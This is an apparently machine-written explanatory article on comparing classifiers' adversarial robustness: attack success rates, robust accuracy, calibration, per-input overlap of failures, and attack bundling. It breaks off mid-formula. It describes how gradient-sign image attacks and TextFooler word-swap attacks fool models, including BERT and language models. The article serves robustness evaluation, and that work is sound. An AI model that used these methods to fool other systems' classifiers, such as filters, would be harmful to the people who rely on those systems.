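# Comparing the Adversarial Robustness of Models Example by Example and by Confidence

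## Attacks, success rates and confidence

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input, such as a photograph or a film review, one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually summarize a classifier's robustness as a single percentage, averaged over a test set, and rank models by it.

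Adversarial examples have been an unsolved problem for more than a decade. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that image networks are still far less robust to them than human vision is. One standard network in their study labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but none of them under attack.

### Two attacks and their limits

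An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within stated limits, to make a model answer wrongly. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They altered a picture of a panda with noise too faint for a person to notice. According to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

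The noise was not random. Training a network means adjusting its internal weights to lower a cost, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The same calculus shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the cost. The attack moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction does so:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Here x is the original picture, J is the cost and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Each pixel's change has little effect by itself, but in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the changes together shift the score by εmn. A small ε can therefore have a large effect when the picture has many pixels.

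Attacks on text usually replace words, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduces TextFooler, a program that deletes each word of a text in turn and records how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it tries up to 50 close synonyms with the same part of speech and keeps only those that leave the sentence similar enough to the original by an automatic measure. It stops when the label changes. One film review complained of characters in "contrived situations" who were "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler changed these words to "engineered circumstances" and "fully", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. Human judges gave original and altered reviews the same label 92% of the time, so a few of the alterations may have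 changed the meaning for people as well.

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a claim of robustness with no threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, such as the one on the panda, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which for TextFooler include the model's confidence scores.

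The perturbation budget is the part of the threat model that sets how much the attacker may change an input. For images it is often an ℓ∞ limit, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 of the full brightness range. In TextFooler, ε is the minimum similarity between the original and altered texts, so unlike with images, a larger ε gives the attacker less room.

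### Success rate and robust accuracy

Papers differ on whether the model must have answered the original input correctly for the altered one to count as a successful attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three definitions of success: the attack must make the model's prediction differ from its prediction on the original input, from the true label of the altered input, or from the true label of the original. These definitions are nearly equivalent when the model is accurate and the perturbation budget is small. For comparing models input by input, the cleanest approach is to call an input a flip only if the model answers it correctly unaltered and wrongly under attack.

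The attack success rate is the number of flips divided by the number of inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of the whole test set that the model still answers correctly under attack. Jung and Szyller (2026) define both measures this way in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*.

Take a model that answers 900 of 1,000 clean (unaltered) inputs correctly, and an attack that flips 360 of them. The success rate is 360/900, or 40%. The model still answers 540 inputs correctly, so its robust accuracy is 540/1,000, or 54%. The two do not add up to 100% because the 100 inputs that the model got wrong from the start lower its robust accuracy and do not enter the success rate at all. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use the relation between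 them:

attack success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy)

which here is 1 − 54/90. A weaker model that is right on only 600 clean inputs and loses 240 of them has the same 40% success rate and a robust accuracy of 36%. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs the clean accuracy too. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, lists a CIFAR-10 network with 95.51% clean and 87.28% robust accuracy, which works out to a success rate of 8.6%. That network faced a limit on the total (Euclidean) distance between the two images. Under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the robust models in the same comparison keep only 27% to 64% robust accuracy.

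The formula underestimates the attack's success rate if accuracy under attack includes repairs, which are inputs that the model gets wrong when clean but right when altered. Suppose that 20 of the 100 initial errors become correct answers. Accuracy under attack is now 56%, and the formula gives 37.8%, although the attack still flipped 40% of the correct answers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured this effect over 36 models and 19 attacks. An estimate made without the original clean images was 3.09 percentage points too low on average because it could not account for repairs.

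Published success rates also differ in what they count. Jin and colleagues' figures fit the usual formula, the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, although they say that they divide wrong predictions by "the total number of adversarial examples", which sounds like a different denominator. On a sentence-pair task where accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, they report a success rate of 95.8%, which matches the formula. Rates can differ much more when an attack produces several altered versions of each input. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for text and vision models, reports one rate per input, which counts a success if any version works, and another per version. If an attack makes five versions of each of ten inputs, and only one version works for six of the inputs and none for the rest, the rate is 60% per input and 12% per version. The benchmark also separates making the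 model wrong from making it give the answer that the attacker chose.

All these figures depend on the strength of the attack. An input counts as robust only if no permitted alteration causes an error, and nobody can try every alteration. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat measured robust accuracy as an upper bound. By the same reasoning, a measured success rate is a lower bound, which a stronger attack may raise.

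### Scores, confidence and margin

A classifier does not compute a label directly. It computes one raw score, or logit, for each possible label, and the label with the highest score becomes its answer. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The number T is the temperature, normally 1. Confidence is the largest of the resulting probabilities, the one that belongs to the answer the model returns. With scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for toad, the model answers "cat" at any temperature, but its confidence varies a good deal:

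| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a very high temperature pushes every probability towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and a very low one pushes the confidence towards 1. Neither changes the predicted label. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied both extremes to a classifier of film reviews. Its mean confidence was 50.00% at the high temperature and 99.98% at the low one, and its clean accuracy was 88.96% at both.

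Raw confidence is thus a poor basis for comparing two models. It also depends on how they were trained. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks have 60% to 70% confidence on CIFAR-10 images that they classify correctly, while standard networks often reach 95% or more. A confidence of 65% may therefore be normal for a robust network.

Confidence also describes whatever answer the model gives, right or wrong. When the answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", confidence rose by more than 40 percentage points, while the probability of "panda" fell below 1%. The margin is instead the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any wrong label, so it is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. If the animal in the table is a cat, the margin in raw scores is 2 − 1 = 1, and an attack has to reduce it to zero to reach the point where the answer changes.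 Some papers reverse the sign. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, the attack succeeds once the value rises to zero. The margin can also be computed from probabilities, but its size then depends on the temperature in a less simple way.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions that it makes with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration requires

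P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test set contains enough predictions at each exact confidence to check this, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups them. One sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, commonly ten or fifteen, and for each bin Bₘ takes the share of correct answers, acc(Bₘ), and the mean confidence, conf(Bₘ). ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

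ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and we use two bins. The lower bin, up to 0.5, holds 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.40. Of these, 20 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.50 and the gap is 0.10. The upper bin holds 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.90. Of these, 45 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. Over all 100 predictions, the mean confidence is 0.70 and the accuracy is 0.65. This gap is only 0.05 because the model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper bin, so the errors partly cancel. The ECE avoids this by taking the absolute value of each bin's gap before averaging.

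Adjusting the temperature T after training can improve calibration with little computation. Guo and colleagues chose T on held-out data, and for one 110-layer image network this cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any of its predicted labels.

A model with a low ECE can still be a poor classifier. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. On a test set where 70% of the animals are cats, its ECE is zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, especially in small samples. Pavlovic calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give about 0.18 if a value on a boundary goes into the lower bin. Attacks add further difficulties because they change accuracy and confidence at the same time.

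### Models that answer through an explanation

Everything so far applies to a label-only model, which returns only an answer. An explanation-based model also produces an explanation, either as a step towards its answer or alongside it. Rationale models select a few words or sentences from the input and predict from those alone. Concept-bottleneck models first score named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and compute the label from these scores. Prototype models compare the input with typical cases learned in training and predict from the similarities. Some language models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer.

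A separate method can also explain a label-only model's prediction after the model has made it. TextFooler's deletion scores could serve as such an explanation, since they rank the words of a review by their influence on the label. But this kind of explanation plays no part in the prediction. In a concept-bottleneck model, by contrast, changing the concept scores can change the label, so an attacker can target the scores as well as the label. Written reasoning is a less clear case, because the model's design doesn't guarantee that the final answer follows from the text before it.

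For either type of model, an overall success rate doesn't show which inputs flip, how easily each one flips, or how confident the model is in its wrong answers. If two models answer the same 900 inputs correctly and an attack flips 360 for each, the two sets of 360 could be identical or have no inputs in common. An input that flips at a perturbation of 1/255 also counts the same as one that flips only at 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked two classifiers of handwritten digits with the same budget. The simpler one misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The other misclassified 89.4%, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

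## Why equal success rates can hide different failures

An attack success rate is an average over inputs, so it determines how many inputs flip but not which ones. Comparing models input by input identifies the inputs that flip for each model. This can matter to someone who has to choose a model, replace one or combine two, though whether it does depends on the decision.

### How far two models can differ

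Suppose models A and B both answer the same 1,000 clean inputs correctly, and an attack run separately on each model flips 400 of them, so both success rates are 40%. In the running example, 240 inputs flip for both models, 160 for A alone, 160 for B alone and 440 for neither. The table shows this example between the two extremes possible at the same success rates. An input that flips for exactly one of the two models is called a discordant pair.

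| Number of inputs | Full overlap | Running example | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip for both | 400 | 240 | 0 |
| Flip for A alone | 0 | 160 | 400 |
| Flip for B alone | 0 | 160 | 400 |
| Flip for neither | 600 | 440 | 200 |
| Discordant pairs | 0 | 320 | 800 |

The limits are easy to derive. Let p be the share of inputs that each model flips, and s the share that flips for both. Each model then flips a share p − s alone, so the two differ on a share

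d = 2(p − s)

The overlap s is at most p, which gives d = 0. It cannot be negative, so d is at most 2p. The share of inputs that flip for at least one model, 2p − s, also cannot exceed 1, so s is at least 2p − 1 and d is at most 2(1 − p). Together:

0 ≤ d ≤ 2 min(p, 1 − p)

If two models both have a success rate of 40%, they can differ on up to 80% of inputs. At 50% they can differ on every input, and at 95% on at most 10%. Equal success rates are therefore least informative near 50%. If the success rates are p and q, the fraction of inputs on which the models differ is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

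The overlap percentage also depends on the denominator, so "60% overlap" is ambiguous unless the denominator is stated. The 240 shared flips are 60% of each model's flips, 43% of the 560 inputs that flip for at least one model (a ratio called the Jaccard index), and 24% of all inputs.

### The same effect without an attacker

Ordinary errors behave in the same way. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines predictive multiplicity as models with almost equal accuracy making conflicting predictions. Its smallest example has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. Two opposite corners are positive and the other two are negative. A linear classifier divides the square with one straight line, so it can get at most three corners right. Four classifiers do so, each misclassifying a different corner. All four are 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree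 on 50 of the 100 points, which is the upper limit of 2p for an error rate p of 25%.

Marx and colleagues measure the effect in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if one competing model replaced the current one, and ambiguity is the share of inputs for which at least one competitor would give a different answer. In the square, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%, because at every point one of the four models disagrees with the other three. With two classes, models can disagree only where one of them is wrong. If the current model has error rate R and a competitor's error rate may be up to ε higher, discrepancy is therefore at most 2R + ε.

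In real data, models with similar accuracy can disagree about many individual cases. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of these near-best models was used.

Even models with the same design can have similar accuracy but disagree on individual examples. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,500 medical image classifiers, trained in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, only two models had an accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of the best model in their group. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on the model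 ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell classifiers to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound classifiers.

By raising error rates, an attack increases the share of inputs on which one model can be right and the other wrong. Two models with 5% clean error can differ in this way on at most 10% of inputs. If an attack raises both to 40% error, the limit rises to 80%.

### Failures concentrated in one class

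In a test set with ten classes of 100 inputs each, an attack might cause one model to misclassify 40 inputs in every class, and another to misclassify all 100 in four classes and none in the other six. The attack's success rate is 40% on both models, but the second gives no protection against the attack to anyone who depends on one of those four classes.

Real models are less extreme, but the gaps between classes are still large. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored 22 robust image classifiers class by class without attacking them. An image's score is about 1.25 times its probability margin, or zero if the model is wrong. They treat it as a guaranteed minimum on the Euclidean distance an attacker must move the image to change the label. "Cat" had the lowest average score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "dog" in the other four. Two of the five models for ImageNet,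 which has 1,000 classes, scored 0.000 on at least one class even though their overall averages were clearly positive.

Two of the CIFAR-10 models, Rony2019 and Sehwag_Proxy, have nearly the same average margin score, 0.222 and 0.232. Sehwag_Proxy is stronger on frogs (0.341 against 0.232) but weaker on cats (0.060 against 0.096), dogs and cars. A buyer who cares about cats should therefore prefer Rony2019, despite its lower average. The pair shows that models with similar averages can differ by class, but it is not a case of equal success rates. Their robust accuracies are 66% and 77%, and only their margin scores, which depend on the temperature, are close.

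Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models have larger gaps between classes. Their figures support this only for absolute gaps. The model with the widest gap scores 0.652 on cars and 0.218 on cats, a ratio of three to one. A much weaker model scores 0.258 on trucks and 0.024 on dogs, a smaller gap but a ratio of more than ten to one. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality relative to the mean, is lowest among the models with the highest scores.

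*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) had already reported class gaps in classifiers trained on equally many images of each class. The gaps were wider after adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, than after standard training. The images are probably part of the cause, since *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that attacks mostly push images into similar classes, such as cats into dogs. If the images are part of the cause, different models will tend to fail on the same classes, which should increase the overlap between their failures.

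Two models can have the same attack success rate in every class and still fail on different inputs. For example, an attack could succeed on 40 of the same 100 cat images against each model, with no image in both sets of 40.

### Replacing a model or adding a second one

A company that replaces a model wants to know which inputs will newly fail. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong "negative flips". Here "flip" means a change between models, not the effect of an attack. The paper reports that separate training runs reach similar error rates but err on different samples. The share of negative flips is often about as large as the update's gain in accuracy.

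To look for new failures under attack, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, attacked seven robust CIFAR-10 models separately on 2,000 test images, with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They then compared every pair as if one model were replacing the other. In one pair, the old model misclassified 40.90% of the attacked images and the new one 40.65%, a net improvement of five images. The new model failed on 109 images for which the old one had withstood the attack, and withstood it on 114 for which the old one had failed. Even when the new model was more robust, new failures made up roughly 2% to 6% of all images. These counts include images that a model got wrong before any attack, so not all of them are flips in the strict sense.

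New failures are hard to prevent through training. The method from *Positive-Congruent Training* trains a new model to keep the old one's correct answers on clean images. When Angioni and colleagues used it when replacing one model, new failures under attack rose from 5.25% to 40.35% of images. Their own method, which does something similar with attacked images, did much better, but on average it reduced new failures by only 0.18 percentage points relative to simply swapping the models.

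The overlap also determines how much protection a second model offers. Suppose that a company uses A and sends an input to a human reviewer whenever B gives a different answer. An attacker alters inputs to fool A. On the 160 inputs that flip for A alone, B withstood every alteration tried in the attack against it, so B will probably answer correctly and the input will go to the reviewer. There is no such evidence for the 240 inputs that flip for both models, though B may still answer some of them correctly, because an alteration that fools A may not fool B. This uncertain group would include all 400 of A's flips if the overlap were complete and none if there were no overlap.

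How often an adversarial example also fools another model seems to depend on the size of the perturbation. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked an image classifier and tested the altered images on four copies trained from other random seeds. When the perturbations were small, a sizable share of the successful adversarial examples hardly affected the copies' output, because they exploited weaknesses specific to the original model's weights. Larger perturbations mostly changed features that all the copies relied on. Adding a second copy trained from another seed should therefore help more against small perturbations than against large ones, and it should help less if the attacker targets both models.

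The results are more encouraging when there is no attacker. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) combined equally accurate language models to decide which predictions a person should review. This left far fewer errors unchecked than using a single model, but required moderately more reviews. They also warn that several models can agree on a wrong answer. Shared flips are errors of this kind if the models give the same wrong answer.

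### Overlaps that researchers have measured

For robust image classifiers, the overlap in failures is large. *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2021) compared two CIFAR-10 models trained quite differently. One learned to place each image near a prototype, a fixed point for its class in the model's output space, with the prototypes set far apart in advance. These differ from the prototypes in some explanation-based models, which are typical cases. The other model was larger and used adversarial training. Their robust accuracies were 51.3% and 56.1%, respectively. Over 65% of the misclassified adversarial examples were common to both models, and for 60% of the classes, both models had the same most frequent wrong answer.

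Serban and colleagues do not say what the 65% overlap is a percentage of. On 10,000 test images, the two models would make 4,870 and 4,390 errors. If the errors were unrelated, both models would get about 2,140 of the same images wrong. That is 44% of the first model's errors, 49% of the second's, or 30% of the images that at least one model got wrong. The measured overlap is higher than all three figures, but it is unclear how far it exceeds chance.

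Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, give firmer numbers for 17 robust models, each attacked individually on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Result under attack | Images |
|---|---|
| All 17 models correct | 3,319 |
| Some models correct, some wrong | 4,210 |
| All 17 models wrong | 2,471 |

On average, these models misclassified about 44% of the attacked images. More than half of an average model's errors were on images that all 17 models misclassified. If the errors had been independent, there would be almost no such images, since 0.44 to the 17th power is about one in a million. Birds, cats, deer and dogs are common among the images that every model misclassified, while planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks are common among those on which no attack succeeded. Still, for 42% of the images, the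 result depended on the choice of model. This percentage is the equivalent, for attacked images, of what Marx and colleagues call ambiguity.

The replacement study supports the same conclusion. In the pair with 109 new failures, both models failed on 704 images, or 86% of the old model's 818 errors. The two models therefore differed on 223 images, about 11%, although with error rates near 41% they could have differed on more than 80%. Models with equal success rates can in principle fail on very different images, but the differences among robust CIFAR-10 models are moderate.

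*Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested translation systems on a common pool of altered sentences and compared the sets that fooled each one. For systems of different design, the Jaccard index was between 5.7% and 18.2%, much lower than the 43% in the running example. This does not show that text models have less in common than image models. The image studies searched for a new alteration for each model, so they measured whether any alteration of an image could fool it. The translation study measured whether the same altered sentence fooled both systems, which is harder to achieve. The index expected by chance is also low when few attacks succeed.

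The choice of attack also matters, apparently more for text than for images. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) ranked images by the smallest perturbation that changed a model's answer. The one-step attack from the panda example gave a ranking similar to that of each of five other attacks, with correlations of 0.82 or more. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by the same researchers, tested four word-replacement attacks on text classifiers and found that they differed widely in which texts were easiest to break. An overlap measured with a single text attack may therefore reflect the attack as much as the models, which is one reason to combine several attacks.

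### Two objections

An attacker who can choose the input needs only one that works, so it doesn't matter to them whether A fails on these 400 inputs or a different 400. Some inputs also work against almost any model, with almost any attack. In *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021), 23 of 500 images produced adversarial examples that fooled every target model, regardless of which of 40 attacks made them or which model the attack used.

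This is true of an attacker who can choose any input, but it is an equally strong objection to the success rate. A model that flips on four inputs in 1,000 is as vulnerable to such an attacker as one that flips on 400. Many attackers also cannot choose freely. Someone who wants to get a particular malicious program past a filter has to start from that program, so success depends on whether that input flips that model. Even free choice is of limited use against a system that requires A and B to agree, because the attacker must find an input that flips both. The running example has 240 such inputs, but there would be none if the failures did not overlap.

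The other objection is that the differences may be noise, since two copies of one model also fail on different inputs. In the translation study, two systems that differed only in their random seed had a Jaccard index of 25.2% on one collection of sentences and 12.4% on another. These values were only slightly higher than those for systems of different design. Attacks also often start from a random point, so a second run against the same model may break a slightly different set of inputs.

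A company replacing one trained model with another will get the new failures whether they come from the design or from the training seed, as long as they recur when it repeats the attack. But a researcher who claims that B's design fails on different inputs from A's needs to show that the 320 discordant pairs clearly exceed the number between two training runs of A, which requires a noise baseline and a significance test.

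## Deciding whether an input has been broken

The 320 discordant pairs in the running example come from 2,000 verdicts, one for each combination of input and model. When an attack finds an altered input that the model gets wrong, a researcher can store it and run it again, so the flip is easy to confirm. A survival is less certain, because a stronger attack might still break the input. A mathematical proof can sometimes settle the question, but Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs often work only for networks designed with them in mind.

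### A common set of inputs

Since only a correct answer can flip, a comparison of two models' flips needs inputs that both answer correctly when unaltered. In the running example this was true of all 1,000, but real models also differ in their clean errors. Suppose that A answers 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly and B answers 850, and that an attack on each gives these results:

| Clean answers | Inputs | Flips for A | Flips for B |
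|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 800 | 290 | 270 |
| Only A correct | 100 | 70 | – |
| Only B correct | 50 | – | 35 |
| Neither correct | 50 | – | – |

The attack's success rate against A is 360/900, or 40%, on all the inputs A answers correctly, but 290/800, or 36%, on the common set. The common set makes both models look a little more robust in this example because it leaves out the inputs that one model gets wrong, and the other model's correct answers to those inputs are often easy to flip. It removes 200 inputs and 105 flips. The effect grows with the number of models, since an input stays in the set only if every model gets it right. A report should therefore give the counts in all four rows, along with each model's robust accuracy on the full test set, which is the relevant figure for someone who will use only one of the models.

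The original label must also still be correct for the altered input. This is usually safe to assume for an image whose pixels have changed by at most 8/255, but changing a word in a text can change the right answer. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose among fixed answers. They attacked only decisions the model had got right, then reviewed the altered inputs and discarded more than a quarter, mostly because the edit might have changed the correct answer. Without such a review, a model that correctly changes its answer to match the new meaning is counted as having made an error.

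The results for the two models also have to be matched input by input. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that results can be matched even if two attacks process the images in a different order. Cinà, Rony and colleagues also found that some attack programs crash on certain inputs. A crash should be recorded as a missing result, because counting it as a survival would make the model look more robust than it is.

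### Separate attacks or one shared set

A researcher can attack the common set by running a separate search against each model, as in the image studies of the previous section, or by making one set of altered inputs and giving it to both models, as in the translation study. Using the same altered inputs for both is the right test if, for example, an attacker sends one file to several filters and cannot try it on any of them first.

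A shared set of alterations is biased against model A if it comes from a search against A. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally vulnerable. An attack breaks 400 of 1,000 inputs for whichever model it searches against, and half of the successful alterations also fool the other model. Assume for simplicity that failed alterations fool neither. A set made by searching against A would then break 400 inputs for A but only 200 for B.

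| Altered inputs made against | A wrong | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 |
| B | 200 | 400 |

A researcher who has only the first row will conclude that B is twice as robust as A, and one who has only the second will conclude the opposite. The bias is larger if the set contains only the alterations that worked, because the success rate against A is then 100% by construction.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this kind of bias in tests of language understanding. They took four ordinary test sets and, without altering any questions, removed those that were easy for one chosen model. To do so, they trained many weak classifiers on that model's internal representation of the questions, dropped the questions that enough of these classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process. They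 did this with 18 models in turn and ranked all 18 on each resulting set. A model typically fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the set had been filtered with its own pretrained version.

The same thing seems to happen when people write the questions. In one collection, the writers tried to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored about at chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. Phang and colleagues had only two such models to examine, so this evidence is limited.

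Their filtered sets had another weakness. On one task, most models answered 80% to 90% of the full test set correctly, but none got above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The scores were then so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank. The filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Comparisons using only the hardest inputs may therefore reflect noise and doubtful labels.

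The bias isn't always large. Hu and colleagues made their altered inputs by searching against one model, Jev, and gave the same inputs to eight others. The inputs flipped somewhat less than half of Jev's correct decisions and between about a third and a half of the other models', so at least one model did worse than Jev. Many of the alterations were arguments or instructions inserted into the text, whose effect probably depends less on one model's weights than the effect of small pixel changes does. But nobody can know whether the bias is small for a new set without testing it. If a shared set is needed, it is safer to make half of it against each model and report the halves separately, as in the table above.

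Separate attacks on each model are the better way to determine which inputs can be broken at all, provided that both models are tested under the same threat model and the same limit on computation. Limiting attacks to the same number of steps does not equalize computation, because some attacks query the model twice per step, once for its output and once for the gradient, and others restart several times. Cinà and colleagues instead count every query and stop each attack at 2,000. They keep the best altered image found at any point, whereas many attack programs return the last one, even if an earlier one was better.

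Even with equal computation, the same attack may suit one model and not the other. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences that had appeared at leading conferences. Almost all had already been tested with attacks meant to be adapted to them. Tramèr and colleagues studied how each defence worked, built an attack for it, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. No single strategy would have been enough for all of them. One defence, for example, used a function whose output jumps when the input changes slightly, which makes the gradient useless as a guide. A standard gradient attack would fail on many inputs for such a model and on few for an ordinary one.

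A fair comparison holds the attacks on both models to the same limits, but the attacks themselves may differ. With that freedom, a researcher may work harder to break a rival's model than their own. One remedy is to run every attack designed for either model on both, wherever it applies.

### Keeping the worst result for each input

When several attacks are run on a model, each input has several results. Many papers report the success rate of each attack and treat the highest rate as the measure of the model's vulnerability. Goodfellow (2018) instead recommends attack bundling in *New CleverHans Feature*, a technical report on a software library of attacks. In attack bundling, the evaluator runs every attack on every input, marks an input as broken if at least one attack breaks it, and then averages over the inputs.

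The order of the two operations matters. Let e(x, a) be 1 if attack a breaks input x and 0 if it does not, and let there be n inputs:

worst single attack = maxₐ (1/n) Σₓ e(x, a)

bundled attack = (1/n) Σₓ maxₐ e(x, a)

In Goodfellow's smallest case there are two inputs and two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | broken | survived | broken |
| Input 2 | survived | broken | broken |
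| Share broken | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The worst single attack breaks 50% of the inputs, but an attacker who can try both attacks breaks all of them. The gap can be much larger. If there are n inputs and n attacks, and each attack breaks a different single input, then every attack has a success rate of 1/n, while the bundled rate is 100%. When n is large, the worst single attack can therefore miss almost all of a model's vulnerability. With 100 inputs and 100 attacks, it breaks only 1% of the inputs.

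Bundling can also change which of two models looks weaker. Suppose attack X breaks 350 of 1,000 inputs for model A, and attack Y breaks 150 of those same 350. For model B, X breaks 200 inputs and Y breaks a different 300. By the worst single attack, A is weaker, with 35% of inputs broken against 30% for B. After bundling, A is still at 35% but B is at 50%. Carlini and colleagues recommend per-input results partly to avoid concluding that one model is better against X and the other against Y, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

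Carlini and colleagues add that the strongest single attack often does nearly as well as the whole bundle. This is most likely when one attack is much stronger than the rest or when the attacks are nearly identical. Adding another version of the same gradient search helps little, but a search that works differently may break new inputs. Bundling probably matters more for text than for images, because text attacks differ more in which inputs they break easily.

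*AttackBench* estimates how much single attacks miss. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them found for each image. None reached 100%, although the best came within one or two points. Scores also depended heavily on the software. When the APGD attack was run under a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, the original program scored 90.9% and another library's version scored only 26%, because it started from five random points instead of one and so ran out of queries early. Anyone who attacked model A with the first program and model B with the second would find a large difference in robustness caused by the software.

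Bundling attacks doesn't have to multiply the computation by the number of attacks. When the goal is only to find out whether an input breaks, the attacker can stop attacking it after the first success and use the remaining computation on inputs that haven't broken. An attack that seeks high confidence in the wrong answer has to continue after the first success. It is still worth running every attack on at least a sample of inputs and storing the separate results for later analysis, because the bundled results alone don't show which attacks contributed.

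The bundled rate applies to an attacker who can try many attacks before committing to one. Goodfellow points out that this isn't always realistic. A service may ban an account that sends many suspicious inputs, and an attacker may have too little time if the input arrives at the last moment. Someone with a copy of the model can avoid the ban by testing in private. Either way, both models need the same rule, because bundling ten attacks on A but only two on B would bias the comparison against A, just as testing both models on examples made against A would.

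### Models whose answers vary

So far, an altered input either fools a model or does not. But some defences add random noise, and language models often draw each word at random from the probabilities they compute. Each input then has a success probability pᵢ, the chance that one attempt will succeed. The expected one-try success rate is the average of these probabilities. If an attacker makes K independent tries and needs only one success, the expected rate is instead

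(1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ]

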